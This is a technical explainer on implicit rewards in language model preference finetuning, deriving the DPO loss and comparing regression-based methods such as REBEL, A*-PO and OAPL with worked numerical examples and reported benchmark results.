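# Implicit Rewards as Distillation Targets in Preference Finetuning

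## What an implicit reward is

Preference finetuning is a late stage of language model training, meant to make the model more likely to produce responses that people prefer. By then the model has learned from large amounts of text and usually from examples of good answers. In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

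*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the separate scorer is not strictly necessary, because after preference finetuning the language model itself defines a score for every response. To compute this score, called the implicit reward, one divides the probability the model now gives the response by the probability it gave before finetuning, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. The implicit reward was at first only a step in a derivation. Researchers have since used it to label data, to train other models and to train the same model again. How sound those uses are depends on what the implicit reward measures.

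### Preference pairs and explicit reward models

Preference finetuning trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label from a person or another model marking one response, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to the prompt $x$.

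To get from labels to scores, most work relies on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

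An explicit reward model is a separate network that outputs such a reward for a prompt and a response. Developers often build it by adding a layer to a language model that outputs a single number. They train it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which maximizes the likelihood of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry model.

The policy then has to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The usual objective is

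$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes diverging from the reference policy. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

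### The best policy for a given reward

This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

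The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, makes it one. The division adds only a term $-\log Z(x)$, which no choice of policy can change. What remains to minimize is the KL divergence between the policy and the normalized distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

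$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. A small $\beta$ makes this factor grow faster, and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference.

Earlier work in reinforcement learning had already derived this formula, but it is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) there are already 2.5 billion responses of two tokens. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

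$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, and the same expression makes sense for any policy $\pi$, optimal or not:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The remaining term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is still out of reach, but it depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and it disappears:

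$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards produce the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same best policy. Dropping the prompt constant therefore changes neither. They also prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta$ times a log-ratio. So in theory, where the policy can be any distribution, the implicit form does not restrict which preferences a policy can express. The proof requires that $\beta$ be positive and that the reference policy give every response a probability above zero. A response with reference probability zero has no finite log-ratio, and the closed form keeps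 its probability at zero however good it is.

### The DPO loss

The loss for an explicit reward model uses nothing but reward gaps, and the implicit reward supplies reward gaps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the one into the other. With $\Delta = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ for the implicit reward gap between the preferred response and the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \text{averaged over the preference pairs.}$$

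*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also expresses the loss in terms of the implicit reward. This form shows that the loss is the reward-model loss with $\hat r$ in place of a separate network's output. Minimizing it trains a reward function and a policy in one step, since they are the same network.

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and each pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. This weight is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found in experiments that the language model could degenerate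 without this weight.

In practice, DPO is simpler than classic RLHF because it keeps two models in memory instead of four (Xiao, Wang et al., 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Quality did not suffer in the original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

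### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.693 |

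The reward gap between A and B is 0.182, between B and C 0.693, and between A and C 0.875. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps correspond to a 55% preference for A over B, 67% for B over C and 71% for A over C. If the training data contained the pair "A preferred to C", that pair's DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.348.

A gained as much probability as C lost, but C's implicit reward is almost four times as large in absolute value because the log-ratio measures proportional change. Halving a probability of 0.2 is a bigger proportional change than raising 0.5 to 0.6. This matters for real responses, whose probabilities are tiny and can shrink by many orders of magnitude.

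The closed form also holds here. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its implicit reward gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 1, so here $Z = 1$. Adding 5 to all three rewards changes $Z$ to $e^5$, about 148, but leaves the best policy and every reward gap unchanged.

The arithmetic is the same for a real model. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so scoring an existing response takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference policy.

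### Where the number stops being a reward

Implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts. Suppose every response to one prompt deserves a reward of 10 and every response to another deserves 0. There is no reason to shift probability between responses to either prompt, so the best policy equals the reference policy and the implicit reward is zero for every response. The difference of 10 is entirely in the prompt constant that the definition leaves out. The implicit rewards for one prompt also cannot all be positive, because the probabilities under each policy sum to 1 and one response can gain only what others lose. Implicit rewards can therefore be used to rank several answers to one question, but not to identify the questions that a model answers well.

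The trained policy alone is also not enough to compute the implicit reward. *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes the DPO reward, up to a prompt-dependent constant, as the log-density ratio between a specific pair of models, and changing either model changes the reward. If the reference probabilities in the example had been 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same trained policy would have implicit rewards of −0.154, 0.405 and 0. B would then rank first, although A is still by far the most probable response. The scale $\beta$ matters less because it multiplies all the gaps between rewards by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

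The hardest condition to meet is that training reaches the optimum for the reward the developers intended. Any two policies that give every response a positive probability define an implicit reward, which is the reward for which the trained policy would be optimal. If training doesn't reach the optimum for the intended reward, the implicit reward differs from it by more than the prompt constant. For example, if the intended rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. If training stops at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the policy has moved in the right direction, but the gap between its implicit rewards for A and C is 0.875 instead of the intended 2.

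*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) reports that training can also overshoot, with DPO's implicit rewards tending towards infinity. The paper's own method trains a policy's implicit reward to match an explicit reward model. It provably reaches the optimum of the KL-regularized objective if the training pairs cover all possible responses and the search runs over all possible policies. No finite dataset meets the first condition, so in practice an implicit reward is an estimate whose quality has to be measured.

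### Quantity to fit, or target

Training moves a policy towards a target, which can be a value, a label or a signal. The literature uses the term "implicit reward" both for the quantity that training adjusts and for the target.

DPO trains the implicit reward to fit preference labels. REBEL (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also trains the implicit reward, fitting differences in the policy's log-ratios to differences in a given reward. The method of Fisch and colleagues, usually known as reward distillation, does much the same on a fixed dataset. In all three methods, an error in the target is an error in the preference labels or the given reward.

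In other methods, the target is the implicit reward of an already trained model. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) measure how preference training changed a small model's log-probabilities and train a larger model to change in the same way. This fits the larger model's implicit reward to the small model's, with each measured as a log-ratio. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) describes a related method, Direct-OPD, in which a larger student maximizes the log-ratio between a teacher after reinforcement learning and the same teacher before it. In bootstrapping, a model supplies its own target. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) present one such method, DICE, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. It ranks a model's responses by the model's own implicit reward, then runs DPO again on the best and worst of them.

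Implicit rewards are also used as targets outside preference data. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows in a short derivation that this is also KL-regularized reinforcement learning, where the implicit reward is the teacher's log-probability minus a reference policy's.

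| Method | What training fits | Where the target comes from | Implicit reward as target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The policy's implicit reward gap | Preference labels | No |
| REBEL | The policy's implicit reward gap, with the previous policy as reference | Gap in an outside reward | No |
| Offline reward distillation | The policy's implicit reward gap | Gap in an explicit reward model | No |
| Weak-to-strong transfer | The strong model's log-ratio | The weak model's log-ratio | Yes |
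| Bootstrapping (DICE) | The new policy's implicit reward gap | Labels from the current policy's implicit reward | Yes |

As published, REBEL takes its targets from an outside reward. It is easy to misplace in the table because its loss contains log-ratios and its derivation uses the same inversion as DPO's. In their language experiments, Gao and colleagues used separately trained reward models, one of the same size as the policy for summarization, and the public models Starling-RM-7B-alpha and ArmoRM for chat. The algorithm needs only a function that returns a number for a prompt and a response. Another model's implicit reward would meet that requirement, but using it would change the published method, and the targets would then carry whatever errors that model's training had left in its log-ratios.

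## REBEL: fitting a policy to reward differences

REBEL ("regression to relative reward based RL") is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which every update is a least-squares fit. Gao and colleagues designed it as a simpler alternative to PPO, which trains a separate critic model to predict how much reward to expect. PPO also clips its updates to keep the policy from changing too much at once, and its results depend heavily on implementation details. REBEL uses neither a critic nor clipping. It predicts the difference in reward between two responses from the policy's own log-ratios, so making the prediction more accurate also improves the policy.

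### One round of training

A round starts from the current policy $\pi_t$ and has four steps:

1. Take a prompt $x$, sample one response $y$ from $\pi_t$, and take a second response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$, which can be a fixed dataset or $\pi_t$ itself.
2. Score both responses with the given reward function $r$.
3. Starting from $\pi_t$, train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimize the loss below, summed over all pairs.
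4. Use the result as the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ and as the reference policy for the next round.

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 1/\eta$ and $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, the first part is the implicit reward gap $\Delta$. The loss is then $(\Delta - g)^2$, where $g$ is the gap in the given reward. Training adjusts $\Delta$ toward the target $g$, which the external reward determines.

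The derivation uses the same closed-form optimum as DPO, and $\log Z(x)$ again cancels between the two responses. DPO then fits preference labels with a logistic loss, while REBEL fits score differences with a squared loss. If a reward model scores the responses in one pair 0.1 apart and those in another pair 3 apart, the two pairs have the same label in DPO, but their targets in REBEL differ by a factor of 30.

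### An update in numbers

Suppose the two responses score 1.5 and 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The reward gap is 1, so the loss is zero when the two log-ratios differ by $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. At the start of the round, the policy equals $\pi_t$, so both log-ratios are zero.

| Difference in log-ratios | Predicted reward gap | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
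| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

While the slope is negative, gradient descent raises the log-probability of the better response relative to the other. The gradient is zero at a difference of 0.5. Beyond that, the slope is positive and training reduces the difference. DPO's gradient never reaches zero. At an implicit reward gap of 1, its loss on this pair is still 0.313, and the next update has a weight of 0.269.

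A log-ratio difference of 0.5 means that the probability of the better response relative to the other has grown by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. If these were the only possible responses and each started at 50%, they would end at 62% and 38%. With more possible responses, one pair determines only the ratio between its two probabilities. Two responses that both started at 2% could end at 3.3% and 2%, or at 2% and 1.2%, with the lost probability going to responses that are not in the data. Other pairs must determine which of these happens.

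In the next round, the reference policy is the 62–38 policy, the reward gap is still 1, and the log-ratios must again differ by 0.5. The split becomes 73–27, and after ten rounds it is 99.3–0.7. With a fixed reference policy, it would have stayed at 62–38 no matter how long training continued. After $t$ rounds of exact REBEL updates, the policy is the same as if it had been optimized once against the starting model with $\beta = 1/(t\eta)$, so the overall penalty weakens with each round.

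To limit this drift, Gao and colleagues, in some of their experiments, subtract from the reward model's score a coefficient $\gamma$ times the log-ratio of the current policy to the model before reinforcement learning. If every fit were exact, the rounds would then converge to the best policy for $\beta = \gamma$. With their summarization settings, $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, each round would close 5% of the remaining distance. The target in these runs contains the policy's own implicit reward with a negative sign, so it is not purely external.

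### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

Suppose that a round ends with zero error on every possible pair of responses. Then the log-ratio divided by $\eta$ can differ from the reward only by a quantity that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Taking exponentials gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

This is one step of mirror descent, an optimization method that penalizes each step by a distance suited to the problem, here the KL divergence from the current policy. Three known properties of mirror descent therefore apply: the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, the expected reward never decreases, and no single step moves the policy far if the rewards are bounded.

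Real training does not reach zero error everywhere, and a second interpretation covers an approximate fit. The Gauss-Newton method solves a nonlinear least-squares problem by replacing the model with its linear approximation and solving that exactly. In REBEL, the linear approximation of a log-ratio is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t(y \mid x)^\top \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the weights. Gao and colleagues show that the smallest $\delta$ that solves the resulting regression is

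$$\delta^* = \eta\, F^{\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t(y \mid x)\, A(x,y)\big].$$

Here the advantage $A$ is a response's reward minus the average reward under $\pi_t$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the policy's probabilities, and $F^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse. Half of the responses in the update's average come from $\pi_t$ and half from $\mu$. This update is the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001. It keeps each step small in terms of the policy's behavior, rather than in terms of the weights as an ordinary policy gradient does.

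For a model with a billion parameters, $F$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so computing it is impractical. Gao and colleagues instead run AdamW, a standard first-order optimizer, on the original loss. The first gradient of a round points in the same direction as the gradient of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an algorithm that uses the other response's reward as a baseline. The two methods begin to differ as training continues on the same pairs, because REBEL's residual $g - \Delta$ shrinks as the fit improves.

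### What the regret bound assumes

The main theorem drops the requirement of zero error everywhere. It assumes only that in every round the average squared error is at most $\epsilon$ on pairs from the training distribution, with one response from $\pi_t$ and the other from $\mu$. Then at least one of the learned policies falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by no more than

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C\,\epsilon}\right), \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

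The constant $C$ measures data coverage, that is, how rare the comparison policy's responses are under $\mu$. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that $\mu$ produces once in a thousand samples, $C$ is at least 1,000. An average squared error of 0.001 then allows a shortfall of about 1 reward unit, and reducing the shortfall to 0.1 requires an error of 0.00001. If $\mu$ never produces the answer, $C$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. So the bound turns a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised learning problem, provided that good responses occur in the data.

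Gao and colleagues support the error assumption with the training curve of their largest summarization model. The model's regression loss stayed fairly low for rewards mostly between −10 and 10. But the curve doesn't measure how accurate the fit is on responses the policy rarely samples, which is where a large $C$ causes problems.

The proof also assumes that the starting policy is uniform over all possible responses, which isn't true of any pretrained model. As a result, the term that shrinks with $T$ contains the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For summaries of 53 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that logarithm is about 573. If advantages are at most 1, this term falls below 0.1 only after more than 200,000 rounds.

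Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, replace the uniform start with a measure of the base model's quality, the average number of samples $N$ it needs to produce an optimal response. With exact updates, the shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most $\log(N)/(\eta t)$. If $N$ is 100, the logarithm is 4.6 instead of 573. They also prove that a version of REBEL that draws both responses from the current policy reaches near-optimal reward with a number of samples and gradient steps polynomial in $N$. The proof covers policies in which only one linear layer is trained, on fixed features, with a reward linear in those features, so it doesn't directly apply to finetuning a whole transformer.

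Their analysis also gives a reason for replacing the reference policy each round. They construct a problem in which the base model finds the best response within about six samples on average, yet plain REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to learn it. The expected reward rises throughout, but the best response first becomes so improbable that the gradient almost disappears. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much. If the reference policy is replaced each round, the penalty can be strong in every round and the policy can still change a lot over many rounds. More rounds require a more accurate fit in each one, since the squared error that the theorem allows per round shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of rounds.

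All of this assumes that a reward function exists. Human preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Gao and colleagues describe, but did not test, a variant for such cases in which a response's reward is its average win rate against other samples from the current policy. The target then changes every round, and the guarantee needs data that cover every policy, not just one good one.

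### Summarization experiments

The main experiments, from 2024, trained Pythia, a family of openly released language models, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Every run started from a supervised finetuned model. The online methods used a reward model of the same size as the policy. REBEL sampled both of its responses from the current policy. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries on 600 test posts, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

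| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 (copied) |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | – | – | 74.2 (copied) |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | – | – | 77.9 (copied) |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

REBEL has the highest win rate at every size, but its lead over PPO shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.8 and then to 0.5 as model size increases. At 6.9B, REBEL's results had a standard deviation of 1.74 points across three seeds. Gao and colleagues also copied the PPO and RLOO figures at that size from two other papers, so the models were not trained in the same setup. On these results, REBEL is level with PPO and four-response RLOO at 6.9B. In measurements on the 2.8B model, REBEL took less time and used less peak memory than both.

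The comparison with iterative DPO comes closest to isolating the benefit of numerical targets. Like REBEL, iterative DPO samples pairs from the current policy, scores them with the same reward model and resets its reference policy each round, but it trains only on which response scored higher. REBEL wins by 7.9 points at 1.4B and 7.1 points at 2.8B. However, iterative DPO used $\beta = 0.05$, while REBEL's $\eta = 1$ corresponds to $\beta = 1$, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

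REBEL's performance depends on the scale $\eta$. On the 2.8B model, win rates were 55.5% for $\eta = 0.3$, 59.9% for 0.7, 70.2% for 1 and 62.5% for 2. Only $\eta = 1$ beat PPO (67.4%) or iterative DPO (63.1%). An exact solution would move further from the starting model with a larger $\eta$, but the measured KL divergence rose from 10.4 at $\eta = 0.3$ to 29.0 at $\eta = 1$, then fell to 16.9 at $\eta = 2$. This suggests that training did not solve the regression equally well in all four runs.

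### Chat experiments

Gao and colleagues also trained two chat models. They trained the first, OpenChat-3.5, using the Starling reward model, allowing a comparison with advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), another regression-based algorithm. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, REBEL scored 8.06, compared with 7.43 for APA and 7.69 for the model before training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, REBEL had a win rate of 17.3% and APA 14.7% after correcting for answer length. Without the correction, APA was ahead, 14.2% to 12.8%.

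The second model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of three rounds, it generated five responses to every prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, and REBEL trained it on the best and worst of the five according to the reward model ArmoRM. DPO training ran once, on the pairs from REBEL's first round.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
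| Before training | 22.9 | 22.3 | 8.10 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 | 8.11 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 8.13 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 8.07 | 50.3 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 8.01 | 49.8 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. After that, the AlpacaEval score rose by less than two points, while the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every round used the same prompts. The run also set $\gamma$ to zero, so nothing pulled the policy back towards the original model, and each round optimized for the scores of the same reward model. The experiment can't show which of these factors caused the drop.

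The settings also raise the question of whether REBEL was fitting reward gaps here at all. $\eta$ was 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. With the first setting, fitting a reward gap of 0.1 requires a log-ratio difference of 100,000, far more than training could produce. Even a difference of 100 would predict a gap of only 0.0001, leaving the residual practically unchanged. The loss then in effect pushes the two responses apart with a force proportional to their reward gap, and training cannot reach the point where the gradient vanishes. The learning rate and the length of training must have limited how far the policy moved. REBEL's advantage over DPO in the first round can therefore show the value of weighting pairs by their reward gap, but it is not evidence for the value of a finite target.

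### Ratio matching and the size of the margin

Taking the exponential of both sides of REBEL's equation turns differences into ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\,\exp\big(\eta\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big).$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the best policy. A policy that matches these ratios for all pairs is the best policy, since its probabilities must sum to 1. In a 2025 workshop paper, *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*, Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda derived REBEL from a ratio-matching framework and related it to DPO and other existing preference optimization methods.

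They also trained Pythia 2.8B offline on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. REBEL's reward margin was twice DPO's, which they see as evidence for using explicit rewards when a good reward model is available. In preference optimization, the reward margin usually means the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses.

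A larger implicit reward margin doesn't necessarily mean better responses. Computing the margin with $\beta$ at 0.2 instead of 0.1 doubles it for the same two models, although every probability is unchanged. In REBEL, the target also sets the size of the margin. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as far, a perfect fit produces twice the margin, and any margin larger than the target is an error.

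The margin also doesn't determine which response's probability changed. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and makes the other 100 times less likely, the margin is 3.9 with $\beta = 1$, even though both responses have become less likely. In an offline run, neither response needs to resemble what the model would write itself.

The 2.8B summarization results suggest that reward scores can also mislead when they come from the model's own responses. DPO's and REBEL's summaries had nearly the same average score on the reward model, 2.40 and 2.44, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human ones 53.7% of the time and REBEL's 70.2%. DPO had also moved more than twice as far from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 64.3 against 29.0. Showing that REBEL's doubled margin is an improvement would require sampling responses from both models and comparing them.

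### Later regression methods

Most later methods keep the squared loss on log-ratios and an outside reward, which in reasoning tasks is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. These methods differ mainly in how they deal with the prompt constant and which policy they use as the reference.

| Method | Treatment of the prompt constant | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL (2024) | Cancels between two responses | Previous policy |
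| REFUEL (2024) | Cancels between two continuations of a conversation | Previous policy |
| A*-PO (2025) | Estimated before training from samples of the base model | Base model, fixed |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 (2025) | Usually replaced by the average reward of a group of responses | Previous policy |
| OAPL (2026) | Estimated during training from a group of responses | Recent copy of the policy, replaced at intervals |

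REFUEL, the method of *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), extends REBEL to conversations. It picks a random turn in a conversation produced by the current policy, samples two replies, and continues the conversation to its end after each. It then trains the policy so that the difference in log-ratios for the two replies matches the difference between the final rewards. The policy therefore trains on the kinds of conversation it will itself produce. Because a learned reward model is only a noisy version of the annotators' real preferences, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) develops a robust variant of REBEL's regression.

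A*-PO removes the second response. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, note that the prompt constant is an average over responses from the reference policy,

$$V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big],$$

so if that policy is fixed, one can estimate the constant before training starts. They sample eight solutions to each problem with $\beta = 0.5$. If two of the eight are correct, $V^*$ comes to 0.48, and the target during training is 0.52 for a correct solution and −0.48 for a wrong one. If seven are correct, the targets are 0.06 and −0.94, so a correct answer to an easy problem hardly changes the policy. Training then needs only one new response per prompt.

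Their tests used four H100 GPUs to train Qwen2.5 models on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the results for the 7B model, including those for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of responses.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | Hours of training | Peak memory (%) | KL from the base model |
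|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 92.8 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 98.8 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 76.6 | 0.078 |

The improvement over REBEL is more in needing less compute and memory than in accuracy. At 7B, REBEL was slightly better on two of the other three benchmarks and tied on the third, and at 3B it was better on all four. But REBEL has to process two responses at once, and it ran out of memory with a context of 16,384 tokens. That is a serious limit for reasoning models, whose responses can be many thousands of tokens long.

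A*-PO has the same trouble with scale as REBEL's Llama-3 run. After estimating $V^*$ with $\beta = 0.5$, Brantley and colleagues train with $\beta = 0.001$ to loosen the penalty. A target of 0.52 then requires a log-ratio of about 520, which would make the response roughly $10^{226}$ times as likely. Few responses start out improbable enough to allow that. Because the two values of $\beta$ differ, the loss is no longer exactly zero at the best policy, so the guarantee for the idealized algorithm does not strictly cover the one they ran.

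The developers of Moonshot AI's Kimi models replace $V^*$ with the average reward of a group of responses. This is simple but not quite correct, since $V^*$ is always at least as large as the average. Huang and colleagues show that the substitution adds a second term to the loss, which favors policies close to the previous one, so even a policy that minimizes the loss perfectly can differ from the intended one. A stronger penalty in each round keeps this bias small but requires more rounds. REBEL avoids the bias entirely by using pairs of responses.

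OAPL combines the estimated constant with a moving reference policy. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, designed it for large training systems where one copy of the model generates responses and another learns from them. The generating copy is often out of date, and the two copies can assign different probabilities to the same text even when their weights are identical. Most algorithms correct for this mismatch by reweighting the data. OAPL instead uses the generating copy as the reference policy and replaces it only occasionally. It needs no reweighting because, with the right $V^*$, the best policy has zero error on every response, whichever model wrote it. REBEL's pairwise equation has the same property.

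In experiments by Ritter and colleagues, OAPL outperformed GRPO with reweighting on three sets of competition math problems. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, while using about a third as many generated responses. The copy of the model that generated responses was at times 400 gradient steps behind the model being trained.

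## Why DPO's implicit rewards grow without limit, and what reward targets change

The regression methods in the previous section stop pushing two responses apart once the difference in the policy's log-ratios matches the difference in reward. DPO has no such stopping point. Fisch and colleagues analyzed the consequences and proposed reward distillation as a remedy, which, like REBEL, takes its target from an outside reward.

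### One label per pair

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven of them prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels best with a reward gap of $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85, which gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred. A larger gap would make the three dissenting labels too improbable.

Most preference datasets contain only one or a few labels per pair. With a single label, the observed preference is 100%, which no finite gap corresponds to. The DPO loss for the pair is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

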